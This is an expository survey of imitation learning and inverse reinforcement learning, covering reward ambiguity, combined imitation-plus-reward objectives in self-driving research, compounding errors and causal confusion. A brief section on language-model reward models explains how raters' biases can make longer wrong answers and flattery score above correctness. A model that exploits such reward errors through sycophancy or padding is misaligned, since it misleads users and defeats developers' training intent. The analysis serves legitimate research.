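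An error model doesn't have to be perfect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows which inaccuracies the standard models can tolerate. The exponential rule tolerates a wrong β, for the reason the planners illustrate. If the only aim is to find the best actions, it also tolerates almost any pattern of errors, provided that in every situation people take the best action more often than any other. A model that assumes people never err tolerates no inaccuracy.

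When the best action is also the most common one, a condition familiar from the chess networks, a copy that always takes the most common action is already optimal. Someone with a complete record then doesn't need to infer a reward. Inference can still reduce the amount of data needed, as it did on Abbeel and Ng's grid, and help in situations that the record doesn't cover.

Skalse and Abate's results are discouraging about new situations, however. They prove that rewards inferred with the standard error models are safe to use where the program learned them, but may fail elsewhere. For example, a driver regularly takes a road with a level crossing, where the barrier is down on one trip in ten. From the driver's choices, a program infers that taking this road is worth 10 points on average. It can't tell how those points divide between trips with the barrier up and trips with it down, and each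 of these three rewards gives the right average:

| Reward if the barrier is up | Reward if it is down | Average when it is down on 10% of trips | Average when it is down on 50% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | −80 | 10 | −30 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 50 |

All three rewards explain the driver's behaviour equally well. If the railway then adds trains and the barrier is down half the time, a driver with the second reward would avoid the road, while a driver with the third, who must enjoy watching trains, would take it more eagerly. Because the hidden rewards can be arbitrarily large, even a slight change in the probabilities can cause the largest possible error. The same happens if the program is slightly wrong about how much the person discounts later rewards.

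These are worst cases. Few drivers value a closed barrier at 100 points, and a designer who assumes that drivers dislike waiting can exclude the third reward. An inferred reward may well transfer in practice if the designer chose sensible features. But its success would depend partly on what the designer already knew about drivers, so the choices alone don't justify the claim that a reward transfers better than a policy.

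### Known biases, new situations and questions

One answer to these objections is to build better error models. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes between adding detail by hand and learning the model from data. As an example of the first, Skalse and Abate cite work by Evans and colleagues on people who give too much weight to the immediate future. Someone might set an alarm for half past six every evening and then press the snooze button every morning. The exponential rule has to treat one of these choices as noise. A model with a bias towards the present can explain both as the choices of someone who wants to get up early but overvalues the next ten minutes in bed. This model makes the normative assumption that the evening choice reflects what the person really wants, though many late risers would accept that.

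*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planners who look only some way ahead, act, and then plan again. Its method can infer a goal even from a failed attempt. If a driver heads for the motorway, meets a closed slip road and turns back, a model of this kind can infer that the driver wanted the motorway and didn't know about the closure. A model that assumed perfect planning would have to explain the trip by assuming some reward for driving to the slip road and back.

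Skalse and Abate also mention experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of human error can produce large errors in the inferred reward and that better models reduce those errors. It is encouraging that partial improvements help, since nobody expects a complete model.

Learning the error model from data requires some behaviour whose purpose is already known. A program can use games with a stated score to learn how people fall short of the best play, then apply that error model to their other decisions. This requires people to make similar mistakes in both settings, but a planner may be careless at card games and careful with lorries. Skalse and Abate also report that researchers who tried learning the error model and the reward in separate steps ran into serious practical difficulties.

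Another answer is to observe people in several environments. At the level crossing, it would be enough to watch the driver before and after the railway adds trains. If the road is worth 10 points when the barrier is down on 10% of trips and −30 when it is down on 50%, only the second reward in the table fits. Varied records are therefore more useful than long ones. But they narrow down the reward only when the error model is roughly right. A perverse commuter would behave perversely in every environment, so Mindermann and Armstrong's three explanations would still fit however many environments were observed.

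The simplest reply is to ask the planner. A planner who hears "Why do you always go to the bakery first?" can explain in a sentence what might take hundreds of plans to infer. Asking doesn't solve the theoretical problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and a program needs some view of when people answer accurately. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people's statements about their own values change with the order of the questions. Still, this seems a minor problem in a narrow task, where a planner may misjudge how many kilometres a punctual delivery is worth but is unlikely to be wrong about whether the bakery closes at noon.

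### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models also use the exponential rule to infer a reward from people's comparisons of answers, and then train the model to produce answers with high reward. Skalse and colleagues' results on ambiguity cover comparisons as well as demonstrations, so using comparisons doesn't avoid the ambiguity.

Suppose people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one of the same length 80% of the time when the question is easy, but only 55% of the time when it is hard and they can't spot the error. Suppose they also prefer the longer of two equally correct answers 65% of the time. The rule turns these percentages into points by taking the log of the odds, so correctness is worth 1.39 points on easy questions and 0.20 on hard ones, and extra length is worth 0.62. On a hard question, a long wrong answer therefore scores 0.42 points more than a short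 correct one. If people choose the answer that agrees with their own opinion 60% of the time, flattery is worth 0.41 points, which is also more than correctness is worth on a hard question.

The comparisons don't show whether the higher scores for longer answers reflect a preference or a mistake. Some readers want more detail, and others take length as a sign of care. A developer can subtract the effect of length from the score, but that treats the whole effect as a mistake and penalises answers whose extra detail was useful. Subtracting the points for flattery is easier to defend, because few people would say they want a program to agree with them when they are wrong. In both cases the developer is making a normative assumption about what counts as a mistake, because the ratings don't show it.

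In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid the raters' mistakes by basing rewards on a program that checks the answers, as they did for DeepSeek-R1. This replaces an inferred objective with a stated one, so it works only when somebody can write the check. People's opinions may be the best available evidence of whether a letter of condolence is tactful, even though people tend to favour length and flattery.

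### When the inferred reward becomes a copy

A program can avoid deciding what counts as a mistake by using a reward flexible enough to explain every choice. Mindermann and Armstrong give the extreme case, a reward of 1 for whatever the person did in each situation and 0 for anything else. This reward fits the record perfectly, but the policy that maximises it copies the person exactly, so a program that infers and optimises it ends up imitating.

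Less extreme rewards can have a similar effect. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* argues that Abbeel and Ng's method is a form of imitation, because it looks for a policy that no weighting of the features can distinguish from the expert. Such a policy can't outperform the expert and reproduces every quirk that the features measure. In the article's example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the program can't learn to do. The program may infer that collecting stars marks good play, chase stars it can't get, and finish with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by playing differently. The inferred reward measures how human the play looks, which is only partly related to how good it is.

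Adding features to the reward makes it match past choices more closely. If the commuter's reward includes points for passing the school gate at ten past eight, it explains every school morning, but it also sends the car past the gate after the school has closed. A reward based only on driving time and delivering the child to an open school would send the car straight to work, but it can't explain the morning when the commuter missed a turn, or the one when they detoured past the park to see the cherry blossom. Someone has to decide that the missed turn was a mistake and that the detour past the park was deliberate.

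## The case for combining imitation with an objective

A self-driving car merging into heavy traffic has to merge roughly as people do, without hitting anyone. Nobody has managed to write down how people merge, but a simulator can measure the gap to the nearest car. People who favour combining imitation with an objective would use records of human driving to learn what nobody can specify, and add a measured term for whatever is too important to leave to imitation.

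The Brussels group added a distance term to its model of the planners in a simple way, by averaging two probabilities for each leg. Researchers who train neural networks mostly use more general methods. They either add the imitation sum to the reward or subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy departs from a model trained to imitate people.

### Adding the imitation sum to the reward

The weighted sum looks for the policy with the highest value of

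E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] + λ E[log π(a|s)].

The first part is the expected reward, and the second is the imitation sum, averaged over the record. The mixing weight λ sets how much imitation counts. At λ = 0 only the reward matters, and at a very large λ the policy copies the recorded decisions.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) apply this form to driving and explain why it suits rare dangers. In a familiar situation, both the reward and the record influence what the policy learns. In a situation the record doesn't cover, there is no imitation term, so the policy relies mainly on the reward. This shift happens without anyone having to decide in advance which situations are familiar.

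### A penalty for leaving the human policy

The penalty form starts with a finished copy of people, π₀. The developer freezes it and trains a new policy π to maximise

E[r(x)] − τ KL(π‖π₀).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the options that π chooses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. The number τ is the price of each unit of departure. The best policy under this rule is

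π(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose people take route A 70% of the time and route B 30%, A has a reward of −1 and B a reward of 0, and τ = 1. Then A's weight is 0.7 × e^(−1), or 0.26, and B's is 0.3 × 1, or 0.30. Dividing each weight by their total gives A 46% and B 54%. This policy scores −0.46 − 0.12 = −0.58 on the combined objective, which is the highest possible score. Copying people's choices exactly would score −0.70. Always taking B would score −1.20, because it earns a reward of 0 and incurs a penalty of 1.20.

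The proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) rewrites the objective as τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π*), where π* is the policy in the formula. The first term is the same for every π, and the divergence in the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the same result for language models and interprets it as updating a belief, with the copy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In the example, people favour A by 7 to 3. One unit of reward against A divides those odds by e, about 2.7, which leaves roughly 6 to 7. If π₀ gave every option the same probability, the formula would reduce to the exponential rule that researchers use to infer rewards from choices.

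The weighted sum gives similar answers in this example unless the weight is small:

| Weight (τ or λ) | Share of A, penalty form | Share of A, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 59% | 58% |
| 1 | 46% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 7% |

They differ sharply over options that nobody took. Add a route C with a reward of 10 that never appears in the record. Under the penalty form C keeps its probability of zero, whatever its reward, because any use of it makes the divergence infinite. Under the weighted sum with λ = 1, the policy takes C 91% of the time, since the imitation part only requires it to leave some probability for A and B. The penalty form is better if people avoided C because it is a private road, and the weighted sum is better if they had never heard of it. (In practice a neural network rarely gives any option a probability of exactly zero, so a large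 enough reward can still bring C in.)

### When an objective makes a copy more human

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that, in games, a gain in reward often doesn't make play less human-like. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, they took networks trained to imitate human chess and Go players and added a search for moves likely to win, which also favoured moves to which the networks gave a high probability.

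For chess players rated 1900 to 1999, the copy alone predicted 53.2% of moves, and the copy with search predicted up to 54.3%. For professional Go players, adding search raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. The programs with search also won more than 85% of their games against the copies they were built on. Jacob and colleagues suggest that good players plan ahead, so a model that also plans ahead predicts them better. When the researchers weakened the pull towards the human network, accuracy in chess fell to 52.4%, below that of the copy alone.

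They also tried Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances, in a version without messages. With a penalty weight of 0.1, their program predicted people's moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weight of 0.001, it beat a search without the penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Its opponents in that test were programs that imitated people, so staying a little closer to human play also helped it win.

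### Waymo's test in difficult traffic

Lu and colleagues, most at the self-driving company Waymo, tested the weighted sum on over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They divided the record into ten-second scenes and trained a separate model to predict which scenes would lead to a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them again. They used these predictions to pick out the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of scenes. In the simulator, the policy drove one car while everyone else on the road repeated their recorded movements.

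Lu and colleagues used a reward with only two parts. The collision term penalised the car for coming within one metre of another vehicle, by one point per metre of shortfall, so a gap of 40 cm meant a penalty of 0.6 points. The off-road term did the same for the edge of the road, up to a maximum of 2 points. The reward didn't cover traffic rules, comfort or natural driving, which the car was left to learn by imitating recorded human driving.

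They compared four methods:

- Behaviour cloning copied the recorded actions.
- Closed-loop imitation let the policy drive in the simulator and trained it to make its drives resemble people's.
- A reward-only method used reinforcement learning without human examples.
- The combined method used the weighted sum.

All but the reward-only method did best on the hardest scenes when they trained on the hardest tenth of the data. That training gave these results:

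| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenes | Route progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98.06% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 96.57% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71.05% |
| Combined | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 87.63% |

A failure is a scene in which the car hits something or leaves the road at least once. Route progress compares the distance the policy covered with the distance the human driver covered. (The hard scenes come from a different period than the full test set, which may be why some methods failed more often on all scenes than on the hardest tenth.)

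On the hardest 1% of test scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 40% less often than the reward-only method. It also needed less data. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the hardest 1% of training scenes, about 40,000, behaviour cloning failed in 7.66% of the hardest test scenes and the combined method in 3.61%. The reward seems to have made up for some of the missing examples.

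The advantage disappeared in ordinary traffic. Closed-loop imitation failed in 2.45% of all scenes and the combined method in 2.81%, a difference about as large as the typical variation between training runs. After training on the full data, the difference was larger, with imitation failing in 2.48% and the combined method in 3.35%. Where the record has plenty of examples, imitating people already avoids most collisions, and the extra reward had no visible benefit.

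The combined method also covered only 88% of the human driver's distance, compared with 98% for behaviour cloning. Its reward didn't include progress, and a slow car has fewer chances to hit something in ten seconds. Slower driving alone can't explain the improvement, since the reward-only car was slower still and failed more often. In one scene it slowed in the middle of a junction and another car hit it from behind. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car went considerably further without becoming much less safe, but a large one made it worse overall.

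They also classified 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of closed-loop imitation. The combined method had fewer side scrapes (8 against 16) and left the road less often (2 against 8). In 15 of its failures, against 6 for closed-loop imitation, a replayed car hit the policy's car because the policy's car was no longer where the human driver had been, though a real driver might have braked. But 7 of the combined method's failures came from drifting into another lane or merging badly, compared with none for closed-loop imitation. The reward had no term for lanes, so the policy could learn about them only from the recorded driving, and it lost some of what it had learned when the reward changed how it drove.

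### Half an hour of human driving

Waymo's researchers used the record as the main source and the reward as a correction. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reversed these roles. Its policy learned mostly from about 63 years of simulated driving among copies of itself, earning 1 point for reaching its destination and losing 1 for a collision or leaving the road. The researchers added a penalty for acting differently from a small network trained to copy 30 minutes of human driving.

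Their penalty averages over the copy's actions instead of the policy's, so, like the weighted sum, it doesn't rule out actions the copy never takes. But it applies wherever the policy drives, not just in recorded situations, because the copy gives probabilities for any situation.

The policy caused a collision in 2.1% of test scenes with replayed human traffic when trained without human data, and in 0.7% when trained with 30 minutes of it. A leading imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6%. The human data also slowed the policy down, from an average of 38 steps per scene to 64, and the simulated car kept longer gaps and gave way at junctions. Reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, so a policy rewarded only for arriving learns to rush. People usually just want to arrive on time, and the penalty brought the policy closer to that behaviour without an explicit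 rule about hurrying.

The combined policy caused fewer collisions but left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. The share of scenes it finished without any accident hardly changed, at 96.8% against 96.7%. Pure imitation still drove most like people, scoring 0.755 on a measure of realism, compared with 0.725 for the combined policy and 0.680 for the policy without human data. On the 200 hardest scenes, the rate of collisions the combined policy caused rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. As in Waymo's tests, the other cars couldn't react, so nobody yet knows how well these results would carry over to real roads.

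### Planners trained on scored alternatives

Many recent driving planners propose several paths for the next few seconds and choose one. A log of human driving contains only the path the driver took, so researchers have begun to generate others and score them in a simulator. The usual benchmark, NAVSIM, gives each plan up to 100 points for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress, keeping a safe time gap and driving comfortably.

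In *CLOVER*, Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept a training term for the human path and added terms for high-scoring alternatives. The planner scored 93.7 when trained on the human path alone, 94.1 with the alternatives, and 94.5 after further training on its own best proposals. The human drivers scored 94.8. The further training used a second network to estimate the simulator's scores. When they updated the planner directly against this imperfect and changing estimate, the planner's score fell below 10. They had to keep refitting the estimate to the simulator's actual scores and limit how much each update changed the planner.

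Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, bent each recorded human path sideways or changed its speed, and kept 2.61 million good alternatives from 95,998 scenes. In 55% of those scenes, at least one alternative scored higher than the human path. Their planner scored 95.1, or 95.6 with extra simulated scenes. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) explicitly combines imitation with an objective in its training formula, which has one weight for closeness to the human path and another for the simulator's score.

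*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, challenges the whole approach because it used no human paths as training targets. A teacher policy learned by reinforcement learning with full knowledge of the simulated scene, and a planner that sees only camera images then learned to copy the teacher. The planner scored 95.3, also above the human drivers. Recorded human driving still supplied the scenes and the points the teacher had to reach, which were taken from where the human driver went next. Xiaomi's team also had to write down much more of the objective than Waymo's researchers did. Their reward has penalties for serious events, a bonus for reaching the goal, and six scores for safety, compliance and comfort, which are multiplied together so that a low score on any one lowers the combined score.

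### Historical routes by reinforcement learning

Delivery routing research has also begun to combine imitation with an objective, but there is less evidence that this helps. Pan and colleagues trained a neural network with a reward that mixes distance with similarity to past routes, and tested several values of the mixing weight β. When the reward counted only distance (β = 0), 31.3% of legs differed from the past routes. The figure fell to 26.7% at β = 0.1 and 22.9% at β = 0.9. It was lowest, at 12.5%, when the reward counted only similarity (β = 1).

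This is weak evidence for or against including distance in the objective, because Pan and colleagues, like Canoy and Guns in 2019, compared the weights only by how closely the routes matched, not by how long they were.

The past routes were also artificial. Like the Brussels group in its simulations, Pan and colleagues altered each distance at random and had a program find good routes for the altered distances. They then shuffled some of the stops. The resulting routes therefore depended on little except distance. This probably explains why a standard network trained only to shorten routes came closer to them (28.6% of legs different) than the Brussels group's counting method did (55.3%). Counting had matched the routes of the real company's planners far better than minimising distance had.

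The network's clearest advantage was on new sets of customers. Its routes there differed from the past ones in 26.5% of legs, compared with 71.6% for the counting method, which has no counts for new stops.

### Who sets the weight

In all these methods, a developer has to choose how much weight to give the record of past decisions relative to the reward, and the two obvious tests can't settle that choice. Tuning the weight for agreement with people leads to pure imitation or something close to it, as it did for Pan and colleagues. Tuning it for the measured objective assumes that the objective is complete, which is the assumption that imitation was meant to relax.

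Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the balance "heuristically", by searching for settings that worked well. They alternated between the two kinds of training, with eight updates on the reward for every one on imitation, and gave imitation its own learning rate, so the balance depended on more than λ.

A single weight may not control the trade-off between imitation and the objective. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (2026) compared ways of training a simulated racing driver to be fast while keeping a human style. One method rewarded the policy for driving that a second network couldn't distinguish from the human's. It gave the closest imitation, but changing the weight on that reward did not reliably trade style for speed.

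Some researchers weight imitation differently for different parts of behaviour. In *SimWAM* (2026), a penalty keeps the policy close to an imitation policy, but the penalty has only a fifth of its normal strength along the direction of travel. The car can therefore change its speed more easily than its path. This is sensible if people choose paths better than they choose speeds, but the designers had to make that judgement.

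Another alternative to weighting risk against progress is to set a limit on risk. *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving company Nuro, uses an imitation model to propose paths and trains a second policy to choose among them. The second policy discards any path whose estimated risk is above a threshold and picks the most useful of the rest. If every path is too risky, a separate policy takes over and reduces the risk. Unlike in a weighted sum, progress can't offset risk above the threshold. But somebody still has to set the threshold, and the method depends on accurate risk estimates.

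The NAVSIM scores show how much such choices can matter. The benchmark gives progress and time gap a weight of 5 each and comfort a weight of 2. The human drivers have perfect scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap, and lose points almost entirely on progress (87.5). *DriveZero*'s best planner scores 92.5 on progress and slightly less than the humans on safety. If progress had a weight of 2 instead of 5, the humans would score 97.2 and this planner at most 96.8. A planner trained for the new weights would drive differently, and the humans' perfect safety scores are partly due to the replayed traffic, which had already adjusted to them. Still, whether the planner or the humans drove better depends on how much a few extra metres are worth, which can't be determined from the driving record or the simulator.

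Rao and colleagues found the same pattern in their alternatives. Where the human path scored below 95, the lost points were nearly always for making too little progress. The driver may have slowed down needlessly, or because they saw a child on the pavement.

### What the unmeasured goals lose

The imitation part of a combined objective protects all unmeasured goals at once, but only by penalising unusual actions. Like the Brussels group's counts, it doesn't distinguish useful customs from pointless habits, so the policy can lose either as the reward moves it away from the recorded decisions.

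Researchers usually notice a loss only when somebody later measures it. A newer version of NAVSIM checks whether a planner's successive plans are consistent, which scores for single plans don't cover, because a car whose plans keep changing gives an uncomfortable ride. When Rao and colleagues' planner trained on more data, its overall score on the new benchmark rose from 50.8 to 56.1, but its consistency in the harder follow-up scenes fell from 70.6 to 32.3. *DriveZero*'s teacher scored 18.2 and 10.9 on consistency in the two stages of the test, while an older planner trained by imitation scored 79.1 and 76.0, although it did much worse overall.

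Ang and colleagues repaired a similar loss by returning to imitation. They trained a second planner only on human paths and used it to choose between proposals with nearly equal scores, favouring the one closer to its own plan. Consistency rose from 35.0 to 75.5, and the total score also rose. People drive smoothly from one moment to the next, so a planner trained to copy them did too, without an explicit objective for smoothness. This supports keeping some imitation, but Ang and colleagues could see the need for it only because the benchmark now measured consistency.

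A deeper problem in the two-route example is that neither the record nor the reward contains the reason people chose A. Suppose people take A on 70% of days because a market blocks B on those days, and the reward counts only driving time. The right policy is to take A on market days and B on the others. The combined policy takes A on 46% of days, but without the market calendar it picks them at random, so it takes the blocked route on more than half of market days. If people instead took A only out of habit, the right policy would be to take B every day, so 46% would also be wrong. Changing τ changes the percentage but can't make the policy choose the right days.

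## Does agreement with people show that a model shares their goal?

The delivery model that agreed best with the planners produced the longest routes, and the Go network that better predicted professionals' moves was the weaker player. Developers still judge many models by agreement, because comparing a model's choices with past human decisions is cheaper and safer than, for example, letting it drive a car. They assume that a model that makes the same choices as people will also achieve their goals.

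People's goals often show most clearly when something has gone wrong. A driver who drifts towards the kerb steers back because they want to stay on the road. Good drivers rarely drift, so records of their driving contain few examples of steering back, and a model can match those records almost perfectly without having learned to correct a drift.

### What 99% agreement can cost

A policy's own mistakes can take it into situations the record doesn't cover. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell wrote in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) that a policy with error probability ε per decision in situations the expert encounters can make as many as εT² mistakes over T decisions.

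Suppose a journey has T = 100 decisions and the policy's error rate is ε = 0.01, so it agrees with the expert on 99% of recorded decisions. If its mistakes had no after-effects, it would make one per journey on average. But suppose the first mistake puts the car on a street the expert never drove, and every later decision is wrong. Then decision t is wrong with probability 1 − 0.99^t, and summing this over all 100 decisions gives an average of about 37 wrong decisions per journey.

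The damage is smaller if the policy can recover by luck. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program continues a sequence, and each answer depends on the one before. A mistake makes the following answers wrong until another mistake happens to put them right. The expected number of wrong answers is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2,

which comes to about 29.

| What happens after a mistake | Expected wrong decisions out of 100 |
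|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Errors continue until a second mistake corrects them | 29 |
| Every later decision is wrong | 37 |
| Upper bound, εT² | 100 |

At this error rate the bound is useless, since no policy can make more than 100 mistakes in 100 decisions. The growth is easier to see when mistakes are rarer. Suppose the policy errs once in 10,000 decisions, and after its first mistake gets every later decision in the journey wrong. It then makes an average of about 0.5 wrong decisions in a journey of 100 decisions, and about 2 in a journey of 200. Doubling the journey's length quadruples the average number of wrong decisions, though agreement with the record is 99.99% in both cases.

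### Asking the expert about new situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts by training a policy on the expert's demonstrations. The policy then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The program adds these labels to the data, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats. The data soon include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

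The improvement depends on how easily an expert could undo a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The policy's loss compared with the expert is at most uTε, which grows in proportion to the task's length T rather than T². If u is 3 points and ε is 0.01, the loss over 100 decisions is at most 3 points. If a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, which may be harder to learn than the expert's.

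Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A human drove the demonstration laps, and a simple model learned to steer from a shrunken image of the screen. Training on more of the human's laps didn't improve the model, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the model almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

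In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The plain copy often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger supplied those examples by adding the expert's answer to the data when the copy got stuck during training.

DAgger still trains for agreement with an expert, but it measures that agreement in the situations the model reaches rather than those the expert reached. A driver who answers "steer hard left" at the edge of the track gives more evidence of wanting to stay on it than one who drives another lap down the middle. Someone has to provide these answers, often thousands of times, so a stored log of past decisions isn't enough.

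### When the quadratic growth disappears

The calculation above takes the error rate ε as given, but a longer journey also provides more examples to learn from, which could reduce ε as T rises. Foster and colleagues found that training on the number of wrong actions does not guarantee this reduction, while training on the logarithmic sum does if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and the model can represent the expert.

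The argument counts whole journeys instead of single decisions. Let q be the probability that the copy would disagree with the expert at least once during one of the expert's journeys. Until the first disagreement, the two are in the same place and have done the same things. The copy therefore leaves the expert's path on its own journeys with the same probability q, and its expected loss is at most q times the largest total reward. With enough demonstrations, q becomes small, and the number needed doesn't depend on their length.

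Suppose q is 0.1. If the only reward is one point for arriving, the expected loss is at most 0.1 points, whether the journey has 100 decisions or 1,000. If every decision can earn a point, the expected loss is at most 10 points for 100 decisions and 100 points for 1,000. This limit grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and no longer to the square of that number.

Foster and colleagues also trained networks to copy other networks. Making the task longer did not noticeably increase the loss in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did in a third task, closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this increase to longer sequences needing a more complex expert network, which is harder to copy.

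A copy that matches the expert's whole journeys closely enough will earn nearly as much reward as the expert, whatever the reward is and even if nobody has written it down. This supports judging a model by agreement, but the guarantee covers only journeys of the same kind as those in the record. In the commuter example, it would hold only while the school stayed open.

The conditions can also fail. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert's choices vary and every decision counts, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) examined models that can't represent the expert exactly. Ordinary training may then choose a model whose error grows with the length of the task, even though a much better model was available. They prove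 that no method that sums a separate loss for each step can fully avoid this. The result applies to language models, which learn by predicting one piece of text at a time and may be too small to represent everything people write.

Steering raises another difficulty, because a driver can turn the wheel by any amount. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a copy's error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert drives smoothly and the system settles down by itself after a disturbance. In the proof, the copy controls one of two systems, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which. It is as if two cars responded differently to the wheel, so that a correction that steadied one made the other swerve further each time.

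The proof covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, including those that infer a reward from them without further practice. It does not cover some more complicated policies, such as those that commit to several actions at once, or experts whose demonstrations are varied enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore changes the policy and the data instead of the training procedure. The proof also describes worst cases, and the simulated walker's loss didn't grow with length even though its movements were continuous too.

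### Braking because the brake light is on

A model can also agree with people for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from camera images showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is a result of braking, not a reason for it. A second model, trained on the same images with the dashboard hidden, attends to pedestrians and drives well.

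A rule can agree with a driver almost all the time and still be wrong. Suppose a record has 1,000 video frames, in which the driver brakes for pedestrians five times, for 20 frames each time. The brake light comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes off one frame after the driver stops braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" disagrees with the driver on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, each time. That is 10 frames in total, so the rule agrees with the driver 99% of the time. But a car that follows the rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

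In the earlier calculation, 99% agreement was dangerous because errors led to more errors. Here the errors fall on the frames that matter. Testing on a held-out part of the record doesn't reveal the problem, because the light and the brake go together there too.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several standard control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In the games, they showed it as a small number in a corner of the screen. Networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the network with the number predicted unseen demonstrations better than the one without it, but scored lower when it played.

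An earlier experiment compared two driving models in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One model received an overhead image and the car's recent positions, and the other received only the image. The model with the history predicted the demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it needed 2.94 interventions on average against 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The spread between runs was large, especially for collisions. Still, anyone choosing the model that agreed more with the demonstrations would have picked the one that drove worse.

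A driver can use history to judge how fast another car is approaching. But history also shows what the driver was just doing, and people usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. A model can therefore latch on to the driver's past actions, a mistake that *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes is also called the latching problem.

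De Haan and colleagues address this by finding out which inputs the expert responds to. They train one network to work with any subset of its inputs hidden, so that each subset gives a different policy. In one version, an expert then labels the situations where these policies disagree most. If there is a pedestrian on the road ahead and the light is off, the expert's answer shows which of the two explanations is right. In the other version, the program tries out the policies without asking the expert and favours those that earn more reward. It therefore uses a measured objective to choose between policies that the record of the expert's decisions can't separate.

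Inferring a reward from people's choices doesn't avoid the problem, because the learned reward can give points for the brake light just as a policy can respond to it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports the same confusion in three robot tasks when researchers learned rewards from people's comparisons, even from large numbers of them.

### Matching human driving without seeing the road

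A common way to test a driving model is to show it a recorded scene, ask for a path over the next few seconds, and measure how far that path is from the one the human took. Engineers call this an open-loop test, because the model's choice doesn't affect what happens next. Such tests can be badly misleading. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple network, trained by Li and colleagues in 2024, whose only inputs were the car's own speed and acceleration. It had no information about the road or anyone on it, yet it matched the best results on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving records.

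A model can match human drivers more closely on average and still drive less safely, because most driving continues what the car is already doing. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second in each of 100 scenes. In 98 of them the driver carries on, and in the other two they brake to a stop within three seconds to avoid hitting somebody. A network that always predicts constant speed might be 0.3 metres off in the 98 scenes and 15 metres off in the other two, for an average error of 0.59 metres. It would hit somebody in both of those two scenes, but it still scores better than a planner that stops in time and is 0.8 metres off in every scene.

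Wang and colleagues at Bosch compared published results to see which open-loop scores predict how well a planner drives when its actions have consequences. They used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in a simulator where other cars react. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions, running red lights and similar errors.

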